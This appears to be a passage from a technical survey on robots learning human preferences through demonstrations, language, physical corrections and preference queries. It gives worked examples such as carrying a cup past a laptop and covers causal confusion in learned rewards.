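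The simulated teachers gave the method an advantage because they followed the same formula as the teachers used to generate the reference distributions. Real people may divide their attention differently, and may shift it during a single movement.

### Twelve people and a real arm

Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm by moving it with their hands. The experimenters told them about all four objectives. Each participant worked under three conditions. The robot either only asked for demonstrations, first carried out the movement it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. In every condition, each participant gave three demonstrations for a robot that had learned too little about the distance to the person, and three for one that had learned too little about the laptop.

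The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved. On a scale with a range of 1, the score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 after a plain request and by 0.016 after the robot showed its movement. The score change from naming the feature was significantly different from the change in each of the other conditions (p < 0.001).

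This small gain depended on the adjusted values of β. When the researchers treated all demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When they applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But the adjustment is justified only if the robot knows what the teacher was attending to. After hearing the feature named, people overwhelmingly said they had emphasised it, but they often misidentified what was wrong with the robot's movement after watching it.

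The question was itself ambiguous because it drew attention to the right feature without specifying what the robot needed to learn about it. Some people who heard that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop demonstrated a safe working distance, and so moved closer than they otherwise would have. Others kept as far away as they could.

Naming the feature did not reduce the workload people reported, and they did not clearly prefer it. Five liked it best, five preferred to see the robot's movement first, and two preferred the plain request. One person who liked seeing the movement said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path. Guiding the arm took about the same physical effort in every condition. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reduces that effort by using the same diagnosis to choose pairs of trajectories for the teacher to compare.

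The study did not test whether a question can separate indifference from inattention, because the participants were told to care about all four features. The question was also always about the right feature, so the variance test was not used. In the simulations, the teacher was indifferent only to the four distracting objects, which the language model was meant to remove before the robot asked anything. Merker, Walker and Bobu suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does.

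### Instructions that show what is relevant

In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), the teacher describes the goal in words with each demonstration. The learner receives 19 numbers that describe the scene, instead of a list of features such as "distance to the laptop". Twelve give the position and rotation of the robot's hand, three give the person's position, three give the laptop's position, and one gives the height of the table.

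A neural network computes the reward r(s | ℓ) from the state s and the instruction ℓ, so one network can serve people with different preferences. With few demonstrations, it can easily learn a coincidental pattern. If the laptop stood on the left whenever somebody demonstrated "stay near the person", the network might learn to reward distance from the laptop.

To prevent this, a language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct answer marks the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant. The result is a mask m, in which mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it is not. Training then adds a penalty whenever a change in an irrelevant number changes the reward:

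L_mask = average of Σ_s Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|.

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to its jth number. If shifting the person's position changes the reward by 0.3, the penalty rises by 0.3. Shifting the laptop's position adds nothing to the penalty, because mⱼ is 1 for the numbers that give that position. Training minimises L_IRL + λL_mask, where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

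With a penalty, the network can still use the laptop's position when the language model has wrongly marked it as irrelevant, if using it explains the demonstrations much better. Replacing every number marked irrelevant with zero would be simpler, but the reward could then never depend on the laptop's position after such a mistake.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated preferences about five things: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the cup. A preference could count each of them positively, negatively or not at all, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one that ignores all five. They trained the network on 40 of these preferences and then adapted it to 30 others.

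Accuracy here is how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two new trajectories. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than an earlier method that gives the network the instruction but no mask. The earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. Replacing irrelevant numbers with zeros worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially with more demonstrations.

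### Working out what "Stay away" means

People often leave out part of an instruction, such as the object in "Stay away" or the action in "Laptop". The demonstration can supply the missing part. Hwang and colleagues give a second language model, GPT-5, the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. They use it to generate a complete instruction that explains how the demonstration differs from the shortest path.

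In the example at the start of this section, the teacher's path passed 20 cm further from the laptop and 20 cm closer to the person than the shortest path did. "Stay away" must therefore refer to the laptop, and "Stay close" would have referred to the person. The words and the path were each ambiguous on their own, but only one reading fits both. If the path had also moved away from the table, the model could have returned two instructions, one for the laptop and one for the table.

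The comparison uses the same difference, Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻), as the constraints in the gridworlds, with the shortest path as the rejected alternative. This assumes that a person with no special wishes would have taken the shortest path. A detour the teacher made for comfort, or to keep an elbow off the table, would look like a preference about whichever object it avoided.

Hwang and colleagues took the comparison from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, 2024). That method alternates between using a language model to identify a feature that would help explain the demonstrations and using inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights.

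Hwang and colleagues tested incomplete instructions with six preferences: to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. GPT-5 found the right complete instruction in 76.4% of cases. Random guessing would succeed about 42% of the time, since a missing object has three possibilities and a missing relation has two.

The completed instructions also led to better masks. In the table, precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked.

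| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 53% | 91% |
| Completed by the language model | 71% | 88% |
| Complete from the start | 79% | 100% |

Completing the instruction removed many irrelevant numbers, but also a few relevant ones. On new preferences, Masked IRL with completed instructions picked the better trajectory 21.4% more often than the earlier method did with incomplete ones. For this comparison, Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of five rounds of completions, but a robot in use would not be able to tell which round was most accurate.

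Two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real robot arm. For preferences it had not seen, Masked IRL chose trajectories whose shortfall from the best possible reward was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method. With perfect masks, the shortfall was 59.4% smaller, so errors in the masks still made the choice of trajectories considerably worse.

### What each method takes for granted

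The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* requires a list of features, simulated teachers to calibrate the variances, and a person willing to demonstrate again. Masked IRL requires a numerical description of the scene and a sentence with each demonstration. Neither method can learn about anything left out of its list or description, such as a houseplant the teacher wants the cup kept away from.

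The two methods also use a language model for different judgments. The first uses it to predict what a typical person would care about, before asking the actual person anything. Somebody who wants the cup kept away from an heirloom fork would probably never be asked about it. With Masked IRL, that person could mention the fork, provided the state included its position.

But Masked IRL treats any feature the instruction doesn't mention as irrelevant. A person who says "Stay away from the laptop" probably also wants the cup to stay upright. A mask based on those words alone would train the network to ignore the cup's angle, even if every demonstration kept the cup level. The experiments did not test this, because Hwang and colleagues generated the instructions from the features that mattered. The teacher also never sees the completed instruction, so nobody corrects the one in four that GPT-5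 gets wrong. A robot that names an uncertain feature aloud gives the teacher a chance to notice a mistake.

In some later work, people can correct the list of features itself. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user who sees the cup pass too close to a laptop might say "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model can then add the distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove a feature that no longer matters, such as the distance to a bowl. Broadening the feature addresses the same kind of ambiguity as the red circle example.

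In seven simulated navigation scenarios, the method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. When the robot only needed to broaden a feature, a method limited to adding features scored 0.59. Twelve people who corrected a simulated arm rated the full method better at understanding what they meant than methods that could only add or only remove features.

The language model still determines how far a feature is broadened. According to the paper, the model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or surprising ones. The method also ignores information about how much a feature matters, so it would learn nothing about the feature's weight from "stay even further away from the laptop".

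### Words that explain a push

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. A push can change several features at once. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) dealt with this by assuming that a person means to change only one feature at a time, and adjusted only that feature's weight.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use what the person says during the push to work out which features they meant to change. They update each weight by the rule

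new wᵢ = old wᵢ + (vᵢ·ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (1 + kᵢvᵢ).

ΔΦᵢ is the change the push made to feature i, and μᵢ is the change in that feature's weight that a language model infers from the words. The number vᵢ is large if the words are vague, and kᵢ is large if they do not seem to be about feature i.

Suppose kᵢ = 1. After a precise phrase such as "stay away from the cones", vᵢ might be 0.1, and the weight changes by 9% of ΔΦᵢ plus 91% of μᵢ. After a vague "Stay away!", vᵢ might be 10, and the weight changes by 91% of ΔΦᵢ plus 9% of μᵢ. If the words do not concern a feature, its kᵢ might be 100, and even a strong push hardly affects its weight.

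In a simulated task, an arm had to avoid a block, but pushing the arm away from the block also moved it away from its destination. Adding language reduced the error in the learned weights from 0.102 to 0.044. The push contributed little directly to the update here, since a version that used only the language model's suggestion had an error of 0.043. However, the language model was given information about how the push had changed each feature.

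The push was more useful when 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car. Their instructions were often indirect, such as "move to the right lane" when the car's features included the distance to traffic cones but nothing about a particular lane. With their corrections, the combined method learned the weights more accurately than methods that used only the pushes or only the language model's suggestions.

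### Goals that are not on a list

In the cup task the possible goals are combinations of a few known considerations, but a person cooking dinner could be making almost anything. Boiling water is consistent with pasta, rice or soup, and fetching pasta doesn't show which sauce the person will make. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot assistant for this situation. A language model suggests dishes that fit what the person has said and done so far, scores them, and revises the list after each action.

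The robot plans a few steps ahead and gives each possible action a score,

S(a) = Σ_g w_g·F_g(a) + Σ_ℓ w_ℓ·F_ℓ(a),

where F_g(a) is the relevance of action a to dish g, F_ℓ(a) is its relevance to a stated wish ℓ such as "something healthy", and w_g and w_ℓ are adjustable weights. An action that suits several likely dishes gets a high score, so the robot can fetch a pan before it knows what will go into it.

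When the dishes call for different actions, the robot can ask a question. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), which is zero if it is sure of the dish and log n if n dishes are equally likely. It asks when

H > C(t) · log n,

where C(t) is the cost of interrupting. This cost is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. A robot that has recently asked therefore needs to be more uncertain before it asks again.

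The robot chooses the question that it expects to reduce H the most. Suppose four dishes are equally likely, two warm and two cold. "Warm or cold?" leaves two dishes whatever the answer, which is one bit of uncertainty. "Is it the parfait?" leaves one dish if the answer is yes and three if it is no, which averages 1.19 bits, so it is the worse question. But Ghose and colleagues simplify the calculation by treating all answers as equally likely. The parfait question then appears to leave only 0.79 bits, so the robot would prefer it.

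Tests of the system used 967 simulated cooking sessions with 30 recipes that the robot did not know in advance. The simulated cook began with two wishes, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and needed about 23 steps on average. The table gives results with the smaller of two language models.

| Information used | Right dish guessed | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes only | 56% | 13.1 |
| Actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
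| Dialogue only | 57% | 13.4 |
| Wishes and actions | 58% | 4.9 |
| Wishes, actions and the robot's questions | 75% | 4.1 |

Combining wishes with actions hardly improved the robot's best guess, but it removed more than half of the unnecessary steps. The right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, and actions that suited all three were usually useful. The robot then asked roughly two questions per session, which helped it choose among the three. With the larger language model, it guessed the right dish 79% of the time and caused 3.1 unnecessary steps.

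Giving the robot the list of 30 recipes helped less than one might expect. With the list and questions, its best guess was right 64% of the time. This is lower than its accuracy without the list, so the two sets of percentages may not be comparable. When the robot also had many examples of how to prepare each dish, accuracy rose to 95% and the unnecessary steps disappeared. To infer a goal from actions, a robot needs to know both the possible goals and how people pursue them.

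Ghose and colleagues tested the system on a real robot arm in only three sessions, with members of the research group who had not worked on it. In one, a person asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and they answered "The bowl", which suggested a salad. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step. The researchers also assumed that the person never changes their mind about the dish.

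Asking a person helps only if they have the missing information. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, distinguish uncertainty about what a person wants from uncertainty about what is in front of the robot. If two medicine boxes look alike because their labels face away, the robot should move its camera before asking. In tests on nine tabletop scenes, their robot moved its camera first and could then ask about medicines by name rather than by the patterns on their boxes. In two scenes the requested object was outside the first view, and robots that asked questions without moving the camera could not find it.

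## Choosing between two trajectories: preference queries

When a demonstration is ambiguous, a robot can also ask the teacher which of two trajectories they prefer. The teacher can answer this question, called a preference query, without guiding the arm or finding the right words. In active preference learning, the robot chooses which pairs of trajectories to show.

A query can distinguish two goals only if people with those goals would answer it differently. In the cup example, the teacher's path passed 30 cm from the laptop and 30 cm from the person, while the shortest path would have passed 10 cm from the laptop and 50 cm from the person. If the robot showed both paths, someone who wants to avoid the laptop would pick the first, and so would someone who wants the cup near the person. The answer wouldn't distinguish these goals, even though the paths differ in both distances.

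The robot could instead show two paths that both pass 30 cm from the laptop, one 30 cm from the person and the other 50 cm. Someone who wants the cup near the person would usually pick the closer path, while someone who cares only about the laptop could pick either.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of each answer depends only on w·ΔΦ, where ΔΦ = Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂). Two sets of weights w and w′ therefore predict the same answers if

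(w − w′)·ΔΦ = 0.

If we measure distances in units of 20 cm and list the laptop first, "avoid the laptop" is w = (1, 0) and "stay near the person" is w′ = (0, −1), so w − w′ = (1, 1). For the first pair of paths, ΔΦ = (1, −1) and (w − w′)·ΔΦ = 0. For the second pair, ΔΦ = (0, −1) and the product is −1. If every possible pair gives 0, as with the walled-off grey cells in the gridworld, no number of comparisons can distinguish the two goals.

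### What one answer is worth

Suppose the robot knows everything about the teacher's reward except the weight on distance to the person. The weight is either 0, so that the distance doesn't matter, or 1, so that farther is better, and the robot considers both equally likely. It shows two paths that differ by 2 in this feature and agree in all others. With β = 1, a teacher with weight 1 picks the farther path with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. A teacher with weight 0 picks it half the time. If the teacher picks the farther path,

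P(weight 1 | farther) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 64%.

If the teacher picks the nearer path, the probability of weight 1 falls to 19%.

Before asking, the robot can calculate how much it expects to learn from the answer. This information gain is the entropy of the robot's prediction of the answer, minus the average entropy that would remain if it knew the weight. Here the robot expects the teacher to choose the farther path with probability 69%, which gives an entropy of 0.89 bits. Knowing the weight would leave 0.76 bits on average, because even a teacher with a known weight answers partly at random. The expected information gain is therefore about 0.13 bits. If both paths had the same distance to the person, both kinds of teacher would choose at random, and the query would provide no information.

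| Possible weights | Difference between the paths | Value of the query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0 or 1 | 2 | 0.13 bits |
| 0 or 1 | 10 | 0.31 bits |
| −1 or 1 | 2 | 0.47 bits |
| −1 or 1 | 10 | 1.00 bits |

It is much easier to tell opposite preferences apart than to tell a preference from indifference. An indifferent teacher picks the farther path half the time, however much the paths differ, and each of those choices looks like one made by a teacher who cares. With paths that differ by 2, the robot would need roughly nine answers to become 95% sure that the weight is 1 rather than 0.

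### Choosing the question

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program construct queries about how a car should drive. It searched for the pair of trajectories whose comparison was expected to rule out the largest volume of possible reward weights. In simulated driving, the program approached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries or did not construct new trajectories for them.

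Volume removal is flawed because it favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict, whatever the reason. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. For two options, the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. The useful query above scores 0.43, while a pair of identical trajectories scores 0.50.

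Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, had already proposed choosing queries by information gain instead. The robot picks the query Q that maximises

H(q | Q) − E_w[H(q | w, Q)],

where q is the answer and E_w is the average over the robot's current belief in the weights. The first term is large if the robot cannot predict the answer, and the second is small if the person can answer confidently. For identical trajectories both terms are 1 bit, so the query is worth nothing. The rule also avoids questions that only a machine could answer. A car that knows its passenger wants to merge at between 20 and 30 mph could halve the range by comparing 24.9 with 25.1 mph, but a passenger would not notice the difference.

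People answered 15 queries of each kind in two simulated tasks and on a real Fetch arm, and in all three they rated the information-gain queries as easier. The robot can also use the rule to decide when to stop asking. If each query has a drawback, such as taking the person's time, the robot should stop once that drawback outweighs the information it expects from the best remaining query.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

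A robot that starts with no idea of the reward needs many comparisons to learn it. Palan (2019) proposed using demonstrations for a rough first estimate and comparisons to refine it (*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*). The robot updates its belief about the reward weights by Bayes' rule, first using the demonstrations and then each answer to a comparison.

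Bıyık and colleagues prove that, when the robot chooses queries to maximise information gain, collecting demonstrations before asking preference queries yields at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the teacher gives it, but the robot can choose better questions if it has already seen the demonstration. In their simulations, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate a reward estimate as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with a robot arm.

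They also tested the combination against demonstrations alone. Fifteen people taught a real arm to reach a target without hitting a box, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants judged the robot better at the task when it had also learned from comparisons. After demonstrations alone, it often gave too much weight to avoiding the box, and when the box stood closer in the test, it did not try to reach the target. The participants did not find comparisons easier overall, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each one.

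More demonstrations did not always help. With the simulated arm, which is hard to steer well, starting from three demonstrations gave worse results than starting from one, because the poor demonstrations had led the robot to assign more probability to the wrong weights.

### Starting from poor demonstrations

Merker and colleagues address this problem in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Suppose a teacher cares about the distance to the person but neglected it while demonstrating. A robot that assumes the teacher attended to everything might give weight 1 a probability of only 5%. The query in the example above would then be worth about 0.02 bits instead of 0.13, so the robot would probably ask about something else. If it did ask, and the teacher picked the farther path, the probability of weight 1 would rise only to 8%, so the robot uses up its early queries correcting what it learned from the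 demonstrations.

The method uses the variance test and the language model from *Robots That Know What to Ask* to sort the features into three groups, then gives each group a different starting belief.

| Kind of feature | Example | Starting belief about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | Distance to the laptop | The estimate from the demonstrations, held as confidently as before |
| Underspecified | Distance to the person | Flat, with no value favoured |
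| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Close to zero |

To make these changes, the robot approximates its belief after the demonstrations by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a precision for the weights. (Precision is the inverse of variance, so a high precision means a confident belief.) The new belief is

P(w) ∝ exp(−½ (w − μ)ᵀ Λ (w − μ)),

where μ lists the means and Λ is the table of precisions. The well-demonstrated features keep their old values. The underspecified features get a precision of zero, which erases what the demonstrations suggested about them.

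For irrelevant features the mean is zero, and the precision depends on how often the language model calls the feature irrelevant. The robot asks the model about each feature ten times, and if eight answers are "irrelevant", the precision is 0.8 times the median precision of the well-demonstrated features. The robot is then fairly confident that the apple doesn't matter, but enough answers to preference queries could still change its estimate.

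The information-gain rule can be used unchanged. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so the most informative pairs of trajectories are those that differ in them.

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is trying to learn about: "The robot is uncertain about how to handle distance to the human. Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." It then assumes that the person considered only that feature, so it interprets the answer with β set to zero for all other features, much as the earlier method did for neglected features in demonstrations.

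### A stove and a cup of coffee

Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, Coffee and Stove. Coffee is the cup task described earlier. In Stove, an arm carries a pointed utensil past a stove and a person and below an overhead rack. The reward depends on the utensil's distances to the stove and the person, its height relative to the rack, and whether it points at the person. Each scene also contains four irrelevant objects, such as a banana and a soup can.

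In each scene, a simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations, one per case, each neglecting one or two of the four relevant features. The researchers scored each robot by the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest. They compared the modified belief with standard active learning, which uses the same information-gain rule but starts from the unmodified belief.

Across all 20 cases, the modified belief scored an average of 13.0% higher after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four queries in Stove, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction of the utensil. The early advantage matters because few people want to answer dozens of questions about one task.

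A robot that discounted the irrelevant features but kept the misleading estimates for the neglected ones improved less, so much of the method's gain comes from erasing those estimates. The Gaussian approximation alone gave worse results than standard learning. If the variance test wrongly classes a well-demonstrated feature as underspecified, the robot discards good information and has to recover it through queries.

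Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. When the teacher had neglected one feature, robots that used explanations improved quickly at first and then got worse. A person who attends only to the laptop never says how much it matters compared with keeping the cup level, so the robot gradually gives the laptop too much weight. This limits the other weights, because the weight vector can have a length of at most 1. If the laptop weight grows to 0.8, the other weights together can have a length of at most 0.6.

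In another experiment, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, standard learning still brought the knife closer to it after ten queries than the new method did. When they had neglected the direction of the blade, even random queries led to similar paths. The pool of trajectories contained many different blade directions, so pairs that differed in this way were easy to find. Trajectories that stayed clear of both the stove and the cat were rarer, so there were fewer pairs from which the robot could learn to balance the two.

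### Twelve people answer queries

Twelve people then answered queries about the Coffee scene. Each worked under four conditions: the standard belief and the modified belief, each with and without an explanation. In every condition, they answered ten queries for a robot whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten for one whose demonstrations had neglected the person, or 80 queries per participant. The researchers told participants to prefer paths that kept the cup upright, close to the table, and away from both the laptop and the person.

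Every robot started from the same simulated demonstrations, with none from the participants, so any difference in the results came from the queries and answers. Participants watched arbitrary trajectories as animations because running them on a real arm would be dangerous. A safety filter would have removed the bad trajectories, but Merker and colleagues point out that a reward learned only from acceptable behaviour tends to overvalue behaviour that people reject.

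The modified belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001 for both). They helped by similar amounts, and the gain from using both was larger than the two separate gains combined (p = 0.002).

Explanations helped in the user study, but in the simulations, adding them to standard learning eventually made it worse. This is probably because the simulated person always considered every feature. A real person comparing two moving arms probably misses some, so a hint about where to look helps more. The user study also stopped at ten queries, before much of the later decline could appear.

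Explanations made the queries easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants did not feel better able to express themselves, and did not clearly prefer any condition. One participant found a cue about what to attend to helpful, while another was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

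To check whether comparisons take less effort than further demonstrations, the researchers used ratings from two separate groups, the people who made comparisons and the twelve people who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study. Physical demand was rated 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was rated 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not statistically significant.

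The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features in every condition. The study therefore shows how well people answer targeted queries, but not how often a robot would target the wrong feature.

### At most one bit per answer

The answer to a two-option query carries at most one bit, and only if the robot assigns both answers equal probability and the person never errs. The Masked IRL experiments allowed 243 possible preferences, so a robot would need at least eight perfect comparisons to identify one. At 0.13 bits per answer, it would need about 60. A demonstration can carry more information because the teacher chooses from many trajectories. Choosing one of 1,000 could convey up to ten bits.

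A third option, "About Equal", helps detect indifference. Bıyık and colleagues model a person who picks it when the rewards are too similar to tell apart. With their threshold, the option raises the value of the example query from 0.13 to 0.17 bits. It also reduced the number of wrong answers in their simulations.

The robot can also ask questions other than which trajectory the person prefers. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds a question about which feature mattered, and reports that the robot learned more from each query. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) instead use a language model to ask about preferences that earlier answers left open, such as whether someone wants their drinks hot or cold.

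### Correct predictions for the wrong reason

So far the robot has had a short list of features. If the reward is instead a neural network that receives every measurement of the scene, it can learn to predict people's choices from something that is only correlated with what they care about, an error called causal confusion. In terms of the earlier formula, (w − w′)·ΔΦ is close to zero for every pair in the data, so no answer reveals the mistake.

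In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 simulated comparisons per task. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on it | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
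| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a low value for the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, instead of a small distance between them. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but the reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement had occurred slightly more often with high reward in the data.

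The accuracy test missed these errors because the new comparisons came from the same kinds of trajectories as the old ones. Training a policy on the learned reward then led the robot into situations where the two measures no longer agreed. The learned rewards scored failing robots above successful ones, so poor policy training did not cause the failures.

Removing irrelevant measurements helped a lot with reaching, which supports starting their weights near zero, as Merker and colleagues do. It did not help with feeding, because the network misused a measurement that the true reward depends on. A designer who supplies the distance to the mouth as a feature avoids this error, but has to know in advance that distance matters.

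More comparisons may not help either. In each round, Tien and colleagues added ten trajectories from the newest policy to the data, compared them with all the others and continued training. The problem remained after 50 rounds, but they did not select the comparisons for how informative they would be.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested choosing pairs by information gain from a fixed pool of trajectories. In some of their gridworlds, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Agents that reach the goal usually stop there, so still water is correlated with success, and the learned reward may favour standing still anywhere. Choosing pairs by information gain was often no better than ordinary preference learning.

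Sorting the trajectories into a ranking worked better. Twenty ranked trajectories supply up to 190 comparisons, and the person only has to place each new trajectory in the order. In a gridworld with lava, ranking achieved an average return of 17.7, compared with 13.3 for information gain on single pairs and 8.7 for the ordinary method. But the statistical evidence was weak, with only five runs per method. One wrong answer can also misplace a trajectory and create many false comparisons.

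If the pool contains no pair that separates two features, the robot can construct a new scene. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the robot draws several sets of weights from its current belief, plans the best path for each, and picks the pair of paths with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats this in different simulated scenes, moving the objects on a table or changing the surfaces of roads. For example, if a laptop and a phone always lie side by side, moving one lets the robot ask about each separately.

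Each of the 25 people in a study answered six queries per task for each method. The table shows the median correlation between the learned and the true reward.

| Method | Carrying a cup over a table | Delivering food by road |
|---|---|---|
| Designed scenes and paths | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random paths in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| One scene, paths based on the current best estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |

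The difference between the first two methods in the table task was not statistically significant. Participants found the designed queries easier to compare than the random ones. The search takes a lot of computation and can separate only features that the designer has made adjustable.

Another solution is to ask people why they prefer one trajectory. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, so the robot could learn to prefer red. A reason such as "because it picks up the large box" resolves the ambiguity without a new scene.

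Their method represents the trajectory and the reason as vectors, φ and ψ, and splits φ into a part along ψ,

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,

and a remainder at right angles to it. Training makes the part along ψ account for the person's choice. In one version, it also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to the reward of both trajectories, so that colour cannot explain the choice. When the researchers changed which features occurred together, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of comparison methods. The reason has to single out the right feature, though, and "because it picks up the big red box" would leave the robot where it started.

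### When the question influences the answer

An explanation can also suggest an answer. When the robot mentions how close the cup comes to a person, someone who does not mind the distance may assume they should. In the example with weights 0 and 1, an indifferent person who picked the farther path three times out of four for this reason would gradually lead the robot to infer that the weight is 1.

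A learner has to assume how people judge a piece of a trajectory. People might add up the rewards collected in it, or judge how close its decisions came to the best possible ones. In a driving game with coins and a distant goal, the first rule can favour a car that stops for coins, while the second can favour one that heads for the goal. If people use one rule and the learner assumes the other, it infers the wrong reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) therefore try to influence people to use the rule the learner assumes.

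The study tested three ways to get people to follow the assumed rule: showing them the relevant totals, training them in the rule, and rewording the question. Each had a significant effect for at least one rule. Showing the totals is impractical outside an experiment because it requires already knowing the reward. Training worked well in the original task, but people did not apply the rule in a new task, possibly because they were tired.

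Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend this influence by arguing that it changes how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They also cite work suggesting that such answers are more like survey responses than measurements of a stable preference, which would mean that no wording is neutral. But their experiments held the reward fixed, and Merker and colleagues told participants what to want, so neither study could detect whether a question changed preferences that participants already had.

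## Setting a table and avoiding lava: planning with several candidate specifications

A robot that cannot ask its teacher, or is still unsure after asking, can keep several readings of the task and look for behaviour that satisfies all of them. Shah, Li and Shah (2020) did this in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* with a robot that learns to set a dinner table. If every demonstration puts the dishes down before the cutlery, the order could be a social convention or a coincidence, and putting the dishes down first satisfies both readings.

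A reward for the finished table cannot express such a convention, because the table looks the same whichever object was placed first. Shah and colleagues therefore write each candidate goal as a condition on the whole trajectory, in a notation called linear temporal logic.

### Two formulas for one table

Formulas in this logic combine statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the fork is in place". F p means p is true at some step, G p means p is true at every step, and p U q means q eventually becomes true and p stays true until then. ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

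Shah and colleagues' small example uses abstract symbols, but it can be read as a story about a table:

- Formula A: G ¬spill ∧ F fork ∧ (¬fork U plate)
- Formula B: G ¬spill ∧ F fork

Under both formulas, the robot must never spill anything and must put the fork in place at some point. Under formula A, it must also put the plate down before the fork. The robot gives A a probability of 30% and B 70%.

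If the robot puts down the plate and then the fork, it satisfies both formulas. If it starts with the fork, it satisfies only B. To turn the belief into a reward, Shah and colleagues give each formula φ a value v of 1 if the trajectory satisfies it and −1 if not, and average these values by probability:

J(ξ) = Σ P(φ)·v(ξ, φ).

Putting the plate down first earns 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, putting the fork down first earns −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4, and a spill earns −1. A trajectory with reward J satisfies the true formula with probability (1 + J)/2, so putting the fork down first has a 70% chance of being acceptable. The robot puts the plate down first even though, by its estimate, the teacher probably doesn't care about the order.

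To collect this reward, the robot has to keep track of what it has already done. After each step, it replaces every formula with the part that still has to come true. Once the plate is down, what remains of A is identical to B. If the fork goes down first, A has failed for good. A has four possible remainders and B has three, but only five of the 12 pairs can occur. Adding the pair to the state makes the reward depend only on the current state, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply.

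### Four ways to act on a belief

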